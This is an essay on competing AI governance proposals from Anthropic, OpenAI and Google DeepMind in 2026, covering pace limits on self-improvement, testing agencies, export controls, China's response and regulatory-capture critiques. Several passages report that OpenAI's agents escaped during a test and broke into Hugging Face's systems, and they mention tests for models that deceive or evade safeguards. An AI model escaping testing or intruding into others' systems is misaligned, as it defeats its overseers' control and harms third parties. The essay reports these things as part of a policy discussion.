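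A speed limit on self-improvement would cover those models. Each country would limit how quickly its developers could put a new model to work on AI research. This is much harder to agree on, because the forbidden activity takes place inside a company's data centres and looks like ordinary computing from outside. Cheating would also be far more rewarding. If AI does speed up its own development, a developer that secretly ignored the limit could build a lead that the other side might never close.

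A complete freeze would be harder still. Betz (2026) reported in December, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that Amodei opposes a pause as things stand but would support a verifiable global freeze on frontier development that included China. He also warned against the United States delaying alone. The condition is so demanding that his support has little practical effect for now, but it gives governments working on verification a reason to continue.

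It makes sense to start with the easy agreements, because officials who have negotiated a ban on AI-made weapons will know their counterparts and have some practice in defining terms and handling suspected violations. But the easiest agreements do least about the dangers that made Amodei want to slow down. A ban on biological weapons would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and neither would tests before release, because the agents escaped during a test. Only the speed limit and the freeze deal directly with recursive self-improvement, and if AI is accelerating as quickly as Amodei thinks, negotiators may not have time to reach those agreements.

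### What a slowdown would cost

Amodei believes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The commercial claim is straightforward, since companies that slow down equally keep their relative positions, although they may all earn less for a while.

The national half depends on how fast AI is now advancing. Amodei wants to slow it from a very high speed to one at which progress "will still seem fast". Suppose we measure progress in months of work at the pace of early 2026, and the United States starts six months ahead. China continues at that pace, making one month of progress per month. American companies could go four times as fast but agree to go only twice as fast. After a year they would be 18 months ahead of China, compared with 42 months without the agreement. Their lead would be smaller than it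 could have been, but still larger than when they started.

The result changes if Chinese developers also automate their research and advance at three times the old pace. They would then catch up with the slowed American companies after six months and be six months ahead at the end of the year. Without the slowdown, the Americans would have finished 18 months ahead. So the slowdown gives up little of the lead only if the companies that slow down are still at least as fast as the ones that don't.

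There are two reasons to think China would not be much faster. It has far less compute for running automated researchers. And to the extent that its developers advance by distilling American models, they will have less to copy when those models improve more slowly. But neither is a guarantee, and the recursive self-improvement that makes a slowdown attractive could also help a follower that does not take part.

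Amodei recognises this limit. As Bauschard reports from the September essay, he argues that democracies can slow development only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed more, China could pull ahead, which he thinks would be a "grave danger". He expects Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he writes, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

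A lead therefore limits how long the leader can slow down without falling behind, and the current one is too short for what Amodei wants. He hopes for an extra year or two, but CAISI's comparison in the summer put China's best model only about six months behind. Using all six months would leave the two countries level, which Anthropic's May paper treats as dangerous in itself. The rest of the time has to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down too. The May paper's target of a 12 to 24 month lead matches Amodei's extra year or two almost exactly, which best explains why he can ask for both a slowdown and tighter export controls in the same essay.

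### Five principles for a law

Amodei became more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines US federal legislation. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

Under the first of these, a company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when it starts training the model and again when it starts using it internally. The assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and the company would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would also run mandatory tests. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does.

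Amodei would give the government power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. This power would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release. That makes it much more relevant to recursive self-improvement, which a company can pursue without releasing anything. Lifland supports the power but expects bitter disputes over individual decisions, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them.

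The speed limit is the most original part. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to make their chips run more efficiently and to write code for filtering data, and he does not want to ban this. But he thinks no company should pursue what he calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, with no human involved or able to follow what is happening. He thinks this may become possible soon. To keep companies away from it, he suggests that a developer that produces a significantly more capable model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

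Anthropic has begun a shorter version as an experiment, with a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. It has also delayed one training run. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days almost worthless. He had compared the September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe course was to stop. After reading the November essay, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

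Lifland's group has modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. If the law covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could try to avoid it by making many small improvements.

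The delays are short because the company continues its research during the wait using its previous model. In effect, its AI research assistant is always two or three months out of date. Even a short delay is worth having, and Lifland is enthusiastic about the idea and wants a longer wait. But the delay falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless the agency uses its power to extend the wait.

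Most of the time gained has to come from the remaining principle, pacing the frontier. Amodei favours blocking companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Amodei's approach slows a company only when there is a reason to, but somebody has to judge whether its safety work is good enough, and a great deal of money depends on the answer. A compute cap slows careful and careless developers alike, but officials can enforce it by counting chips and checking what the chips are running. The cap looks more dependable, at least for the next few years, because nobody can yet prove much about the safety of a frontier model.

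Amodei also takes positions on two disputes in Congress, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes approvingly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei thinks a federal law should mostly set minimum standards, leaving states free to pass stricter rules in most areas. He also thinks a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes through a lack of reasonable care.

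These proposals are all domestic legislation. Lifland notes that the November essay rarely mentions international coordination, and infers that Amodei thinks the risks can become very small without it. If Congress passed the five principles and China did nothing similar, the United States' lead would shrink by the full length of the slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the country's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. Amodei asks Congress to pass three bills on chip controls: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

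### What changed after May

In the May paper, most of the danger comes from China, and Anthropic does not ask American companies to slow down. By September, Amodei was most worried by an event at an American company, and he wanted American companies to slow down with the lead they already had. His plan also included agreement with other governments and named a first subject for negotiation, whereas the May paper had gone no further than dialogue between experts.

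The policy towards China's chip supply did not change. In the September essay, Amodei told Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also wanted Washington to stop smuggling and restrict China's use of data centres abroad. In November he put export controls and talks with China in the same step of the plan.

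A slowdown gives the United States something to bargain with that the May strategy lacked. Washington could offer to hold its own companies back if China did the same, without selling any chips. Lifland would go further and pause AI research first, partly to convince China that the offer was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rules out pausing first, and he does not specify what limit on American development he would trade for a Chinese one. China's commerce ministry dismissed the September essay as a Cold War script within two days of its publication.

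## The case for common standards set by public institutes

In its blueprint for federal legislation, published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI asks for much less than Amodei's proposed slowdown. A public agency would test the most capable models and track how quickly AI is automating its own development. OpenAI wants elected governments to decide how fast AI should advance, and thinks they need reliable measurements first.

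### From state laws to a federal framework

OpenAI would start with rules states have already written: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It thinks they agree on the essentials and wants Congress to turn them into federal law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Developers would have to test for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents and secure their unreleased model weights. The law would also protect whistleblowers and penalise violations. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), described the state laws as groundwork for a "US-led global framework".

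In exchange, federal law would override state laws on the same risks. States could still legislate on matters such as child protection and electricity. A single set of rules is easier for a company to follow. OpenAI also argues in *Keeping America out in front on AI* that a patchwork of state rules could slow American companies while China pursues a national strategy.

### Tests without a veto

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI, the federal testing body, permanent and to give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computing. Other agencies would lend it experts and share secret information about cyberattacks and weapons. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before releasing them publicly.

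CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how risky the finished product is. It could recommend changes but not block the release. The company would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because of a staff shortage, the company could release the model without penalty.

Amodei's agency, by contrast, could block a model that failed. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined OpenAI by September, defended the weaker version. He argued that the tests would not turn into a licensing system if a civilian agency ran them, mostly outside classified channels. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, also had few objections to a test that has a deadline and doesn't by itself stop a release. He expected the government to step in if the results were alarming enough, whether or not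 the law gave it that power.

The government showed within weeks that it was willing to do so, when it froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June with an export-control order. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. The government can therefore block models even if the law gives it no veto, but officials then have to improvise. Amodei's defined process looks better for both companies and the public, because when officials improvise, companies can't predict when they will act and the public can't rely on them to act when they should.

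### Measuring self-improvement

OpenAI also proposes that organisations certified by CAISI periodically assess the leading developers, to cover what tests before release miss. The assessors would look at progress towards recursive self-improvement, the internal use of highly capable models, the security of model weights and how the company monitors its systems. The yearly audits are narrower and check whether the company is complying with the law and its own safety framework.

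There is no agreed measure of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI acknowledges this and wants CAISI to develop one urgently with developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners. One candidate is the length of the research tasks that AI can complete. In September, OpenAI said its agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. But people may still have to choose the tasks and check the results, so a government couldn't judge from task length alone how much faster the company's research is going, and CAISI would probably need several indicators.

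The international part of the plan uses the same measurements. Other governments have testing bodies too, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with American developers. OpenAI wants this network of institutes to develop common ways of evaluating models and reporting progress towards self-improvement. It fears that without common methods, developers will feel more pressure to race because they can't tell how far their rivals have got. If governments later agreed on safeguards, the institutes would already have the methods and trained staff to check whether each country was applying them.

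This order makes sense, because two governments can hardly limit something they measure differently. But better information could make a race worse. A government that learned a rival was close to automating its research might tell its own companies to hurry. Shared measurement is therefore much more useful if governments have some idea beforehand how they will use the results.

OpenAI also leaves a large gap in the blueprint by asking "democratic nations" to make their safety frameworks compatible without mentioning China. Common methods among allies would spare companies from repeating tests in every country, but they would not let any ally see what Chinese laboratories are doing.

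### Why a lead in chips counts as safety

In the same part of the blueprint, OpenAI asks the US government to strengthen export controls, close loopholes and invest in chips, energy and data centres. It briefly justifies calling this a safety strategy by saying that enough compute would let the United States "evaluate, govern, and deploy frontier AI systems" when national security demands it.

Evaluation is a weak reason for a national lead, because testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one. Khan (2026), who analyzed the blueprint closely for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, expects CAISI to have more trouble paying for experts than for chips. Deployment is a military and economic reason for a lead, and it makes people safer only if the United States uses the systems well.

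The ability to govern AI is a better reason. The United States can regulate companies that train their models there. If the most capable models came from Chinese data centres, CAISI would have no right to test them before release or to ask how their developers used them internally. It was able to test DeepSeek's models only because DeepSeek had made them available.

OpenAI's argument requires the best models to be American, but a lead of one month would be enough, far less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. It also depends on the rest of OpenAI's blueprint becoming law. Until Congress gives CAISI the right to inspect frontier models, a lead in compute mainly ensures that the most dangerous models are built in the US.

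### The missing prerequisites

Khan's main objection is that California's law could lose its force before the federal system is able to replace it. Most of the requirements OpenAI lists depend on things that do not exist yet: agreed tests for severe risks, a measure of self-improvement and a supply of qualified assessors. Building these will take years, while Congress could override the states with a single vote.

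Khan is a little unfair to call these prerequisites unstated. OpenAI says that CAISI must build up its expertise before mandatory testing starts, that CAISI's new duties should arrive gradually, and that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place". But a framework is formally in place as soon as the president signs it, and OpenAI doesn't say how ready CAISI must be before the state laws lapse. So the danger Khan describes is real, but Congress could avoid it by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working.

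Khan also complains that OpenAI never defines "severe risk" or "critical safety incident", terms that several of its requirements depend on. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. The missing definitions matter less in a nine-page outline than they would in a bill, and Congress could borrow some from California.

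The rule on missed deadlines is a more serious problem, because it would remain after CAISI was fully operating. Khan reads a draft House bill as implying a budget of roughly $100 million a year, from which CAISI would have to hire experts whom AI companies can pay much more. Whenever CAISI fell behind, which would be most likely when it was busiest, models would be released untested. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. That would delay a company by a few weeks at most and remove much of the incentive to keep the agency short of staff.

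Khan also questions the need for a private industry of assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could probably start sooner, and their income wouldn't depend on the companies they were assessing. OpenAI prefers several sources of expertise to a single gatekeeper. That would be a good reason to let outsiders test models as well, but not to keep the government from doing the assessments itself.

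The choice of measurements matters as much as the choice of assessors. Khan observes that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous. CAISI would write the benchmark, but with the developers' help and data. Khan accepts that the agency needs their knowledge, but asks for published methods, independent validation and final authorship by CAISI. Without those protections, a company could influence the rule simply by knowing more than the officials who write it.

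Mowshowitz has a different worry about preemption. He thinks the state laws are already compromises and that Congress would probably weaken them further. If Congress then overrode every state law on frontier risk and never returned to the subject, the country would have given up a great deal for modest transparency. He also considers million-dollar fines far too small to make a frontier developer comply.

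By 10 September, Congress had not created the gap that Khan feared, because it had been slow to pass any framework. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI wanted one before Congress adjourned in December. OpenAI had also endorsed four California bills without waiting for Congress to act. Two of them would help build what Khan said was missing. One would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would require AI auditors to register and to be independent.

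### What OpenAI added after June

OpenAI's position moved closer to Amodei's over the summer. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that international standards should also help determine "when and how development should slow or stop". The June blueprint would have given governments information about the pace of AI but no criteria for when to change it. Lehane also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. That promise doesn't depend on what OpenAI's rivals do, but OpenAI decides when it applies.

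OpenAI wanted the first industry standard to require developers to watch for models pursuing goals in ways their users did not intend. It also wanted companies to notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's. On 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, with the United States in the lead. Two days later, Altman took the call for global standards to the UN Security Council.

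OpenAI has also offered China more than the blueprint suggests. In May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping, Lehane said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. He thought the United States could use its lead to create one, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July, Altman wrote in the Financial Times that a US-led forum could make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported.

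Altman's offer of access to technology is an inducement that Anthropic's May paper lacks. Its value to China depends on what the technology includes. If Altman means American chips, the offer conflicts with the tighter export controls that OpenAI requested a month earlier. If he means only the use of American models, the offer is worth much less to China, whose own models are about six months behind.

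### Hassabis's standards body

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for international cooperation on AI risks in early 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. He was worried about people misusing the technology and about systems becoming more autonomous. In June, he told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories.

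Hassabis published a specific plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He proposes an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. AI companies would provide most of the money, which he thinks is necessary to attract good researchers and pay for large-scale testing. Axios reported that he wanted most board members to be independent and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

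The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, companies would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether they tried to deceive people or get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass. Once the process proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

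Hassabis would therefore give a largely industry-funded body a power that OpenAI would deny to a government agency. But his pass requirement applies only to deployment, so a company could keep using a failed model to build its successor. OpenAI's assessors would look for this but couldn't stop it. In June Amodei proposed letting the government block models that fail testing, and in November he extended that power to training and internal use. His plan is therefore the most complete of the three on recursive self-improvement. Hassabis mainly addresses that danger by proposing that the standards body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the situation became serious enough.

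Hassabis's proposed rules could apply to models from any country, open or closed, and he hopes they would become a starting point for international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only incentive he gives them is access to the American market. That incentive could work for a company selling subscriptions to American businesses, but it gives much less control over open-weight models, which people can download from anywhere. OpenAI's blueprint includes a smaller version of the same incentive, since federal agencies would not use frontier models that lacked a recognised safety evaluation.

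### From a public agency to an industry body

In late July, when the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* appeared, it seemed the AI industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA. By the end of September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without the government. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three had wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

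Li Jia (2026), summarising The Information's reporting for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes the failure to public opposition from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The administration was also wary of anything that might slow American developers. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't.

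The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. OpenAI had wanted CAISI to do much of this. Some of the new body's planners also want it to run its own tests, because they doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models. Their doubt supports Khan's concern about capacity. Nobody has settled how the two organisations would divide the work, and the founders have not said how the new one would enforce its rules.

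Without federal oversight, the body would also lack an important part of the FINRA model, the federal backing that keeps stockbrokers from ignoring FINRA. An AI company that disliked the new authority's standards could stay out, and Li reports that the founders don't expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of evaluations. Microsoft, which founded the Frontier Model Forum with the same three companies, is not a founder of the new authority.

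A private body is also less useful for international agreements. It could share test methods with the UK's institute, but it couldn't commit the United States to anything or give a foreign government access to American laboratories. OpenAI says industry standards should complement federal law rather than replace it. Such standards may still be worth having while Congress deliberates, especially if CAISI can later adopt their test methods.

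Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now agree that outsiders should test frontier models before release. They disagree much more about enforcement and what they would offer China.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is to be standardised** | Testing, security, incident reports and access for embedded evaluators; later, the pace of development | Testing, audits, incident reports and measures of self-improvement; since September, also when to slow or stop | Tests before release, with regularly updated benchmarks |
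| **Who enforces it** | A government agency that can block training, internal use or release | CAISI tests models but cannot block them; the law penalises companies that neglect their duties | An industry-funded body under federal oversight; models would eventually have to pass to enter the US market |
| **What is offered to China** | Expert dialogue in May; since September, a series of agreements starting with a ban on AI-made biological weapons | Membership of a US-led body; access to technology for countries that follow the rules | No specific offer; Hassabis hopes for shared international standards |
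| **What is asked on export controls** | Tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against smuggling and remote access | Stronger controls and fewer loopholes | Nothing in Hassabis's July plan |
| **Whether the offer depends on rivals** | Embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait do not; a long slowdown does | The promise to stop unsafe work does not; common standards do | Voluntary testing need not; a slowdown would be coordinated among frontier developers |

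## Critics who say the two aims conflict

Chinese officials, David Sacks, a senior adviser to President Trump, and a group of researchers who want to halt AI development all distrust the way the companies combine safety rules with national advantage. The officials suspect that the rules are meant to protect the American lead, while Sacks suspects that they are meant to protect the companies. The researchers think that anyone who believed the companies' warnings would trade the lead for safety.

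### Beijing's objection

At a press briefing on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about it. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. According to the state news agency Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he also urged all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development together. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown in those remarks.

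The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, had been blunter the day before, dismissing the essay as a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial quoted by ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). It made a longer case on 18 September in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), drawing on interviews with Chinese technology analysts. All the analysts the article quotes agree with the government, so it reflects Beijing's position better than the range of Chinese expert opinion.

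Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics said the American demands use the language of safety to preserve an American advantage. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thinks the front-runners want to turn a short-term technical lead into "lasting institutional barriers". If China accepted common limits while the United States continued to deny it chips, the rules would keep China in second place.

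Amodei says openly that he wants a slowdown that keeps the American lead and a ban on selling powerful chips to China, so the analysts looking for a hidden motive don't need one. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institution, put the difficulty more neutrally to ABC News. If the United States wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

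Chinese writers also have reason to doubt that access to American models could make up for the missing chips. When the US government froze Anthropic's best models in June, it demanded that the company cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run China Daily, compared the order to Cold War tactics. Altman has offered countries that follow the rules access to technology, but after June any government would have to wonder how long that access would last.

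The usual reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that China does the same. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing uses every tool of state power to favour its own technology companies. Some Chinese scholars say this too. Di's *China's AI Strategy* recommends "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help the companies much, because a rival that pursues its own advantage this hard is unlikely to agree to give up a chance of catching up.

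A better reply is that a rule can serve American interests and still reduce a danger that China shares. The Financial Times opinion piece *China's own Mythos is coming* calls for a halt to all exports of AI chips to China and argues that this would not rule out cooperation on safety. That seems right for narrow subjects such as biological weapons. Beijing's objection is much harder to answer when the subject is limits on the pace of development, because the two countries would be negotiating partly over the lead itself.

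### What China proposes instead

In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi Jinping opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. He also opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". He evidently meant export controls, but his words describe Amodei's coalition of democracies almost as well.

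The Chinese government went into more detail in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Most of the plan's thirteen points concern spreading the technology: building data centres and power supplies, sharing data, using AI in industry and public services, and helping developing countries catch up. On safety, it calls on countries to assess risks promptly, manage AI systems by level of risk, build a system for testing them, and share information about threats and emergencies. The UN would be the main forum, and existing international bodies would write the technical standards.

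Much of the safety section of China's plan resembles what OpenAI wants from its network of testing institutes. The plan does not limit compute or the pace of development, and it gives nobody the power to block a model. China is therefore asking for a loose safety standard and wider access to AI, while Amodei is asking for a strict standard, a pace limit and narrower access.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters. He warned that AI could otherwise become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The organization would help countries share technology, train people and align their rules. Under the 2025 proposal it would have no inspectors, unlike the nuclear-style agency that OpenAI's leaders imagined in 2023. OpenAI has since suggested a global body led by the United States with China as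 a member, so each side has proposed an institution that it would lead.

Support for open-weight models is the most distinctive part of the Chinese position. The Action Plan calls for cross-border open-source communities, and Chinese companies have published many of the most widely used models. The Global Times cites Hugging Face figures in which Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on the platform, more than American models. Developers have built over 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. Open-weight models benefit countries that can't afford American subscriptions or don't trust Washington to keep them running.

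Open weights fit badly with almost every safety proposal from the American companies, because nobody can recall a published model or stop its users from removing the safeguards. They also suit a company that is behind, since giving a model away helps it win users from a stronger rival. China may not keep its models open. Hsu writes in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to some models. If Beijing restricts China's best models, a safety agreement will become easier to enforce, but China will have less to offer the developing world.

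Chinese developers have also made their own safety commitments. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed a set that a Chinese industry alliance had drafted. They promised to maintain safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and fund safety research. The signatories included DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which signed the Seoul commitments. But the Chinese text lacks Seoul's most demanding promise, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to stop if a model crosses them.

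Chinese law is stricter than these promises. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. No American federal law requires anything similar before release. But the Chinese assessment mostly covers political and other forbidden content, so it reveals little about whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Chinese officials have shown some interest in wider risks. ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

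### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, answered Amodei and Altman within a day. He told them that they are the frontier, so they can simply agree not to build superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to what they wanted in return: an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process to replace product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator.

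Sacks thinks lawsuits and customers already discipline AI companies, and he doubts the danger is as great as the companies say. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Safety rules can favour established companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose evaluations, audits and compliance staff cost $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a challenger with $200 million would spend 10%. Liu Dian of Fudan University made this argument to the Global Times, predicting that such rules would slow competitors more than the leaders.

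Leading companies also gain when the law copies what they already do. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 partly on the grounds that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This pattern fits the capture theory, but it would also appear if companies had defeated every stricter bill.

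The companies mainly reply that small developers are exempt. Anthropic, for instance, praised SB 53 for sparing startups. Exemptions don't help a challenger that has just grown past the threshold, but a company able to compete at that scale can afford an audit, because its other costs are much larger than testing. According to the Global Times, Anthropic has promised more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business over ten years, $45 billion to the data-centre company Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, another cloud company.

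Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. If a test required a model to keep its safeguards after release, they might be unable to pass it. Such a rule could be justified for a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it would also remove the cheapest competition that Anthropic and OpenAI face. Regulators would have to set the threshold high enough to catch only the dangerous models, and they shouldn't rely on the closed companies to tell them where that is.

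Sacks's alternative, liability, can deter a company from selling a faulty product, but courts act after the damage, and no payment could make up for the worst outcomes that Amodei describes. Governments can also combine liability with testing. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove negligence. These rules will apply alongside the EU's AI Act. In his November essay, Amodei also wanted companies that comply with safety rules to remain liable for careless harm, so his plan no longer fits Sacks's description, and may never have.

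### The stock-market plans

Critics also point to the timing of Amodei's essay. The Global Times, citing Reuters, reports that it appeared a day after news that Anthropic wants to raise $100 billion on the stock market at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Zhang suggests that a slowdown would let the company present weak revenue growth as responsible leadership. A Chinese commentary translated by the China newsletter Sinocism adds that Anthropic will reportedly tell investors its potential market could exceed $30 trillion. The company would then be promising investors enormous growth while telling the public that the technology is moving too fast.

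The plans give Anthropic a reason to want rules that its rivals find harder to meet, but they don't explain the statements made on 12 September. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) sets these out hour by hour. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay an hour after it appeared, Altman 90 minutes later and Hassabis that evening. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic was therefore preparing to sell shares and OpenAI had just put off doing so, yet both asked for a slower pace.

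Warning that AI could kill everyone is also an odd way to attract investors. Days before the essay, Anthropic's head of alignment science had publicly put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. Mok thinks the executives' fear is probably real and that commercial and political motives shape how they express it. That seems the most sensible reading, so their motives don't show whether the proposals are good.

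The companies' conduct is better evidence. In September, the Global Times could fairly say that Anthropic had not slowed its own work, and that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only days before endorsing the idea. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and begun its 14-day wait. Both steps are sacrifices, though very small ones compared with what it says the danger requires.

### The leaked bill

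The most specific evidence for capture is a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the 37-page draft never mentions Anthropic. But Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, responded to the criticism by promising to revise the text.

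The draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It also uses a revenue test of $500 million. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the developer could pay its own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on their findings. Evaluators who saw an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

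To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the court agreed, it could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

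Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) finds the draft weaker in several ways. Under it, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

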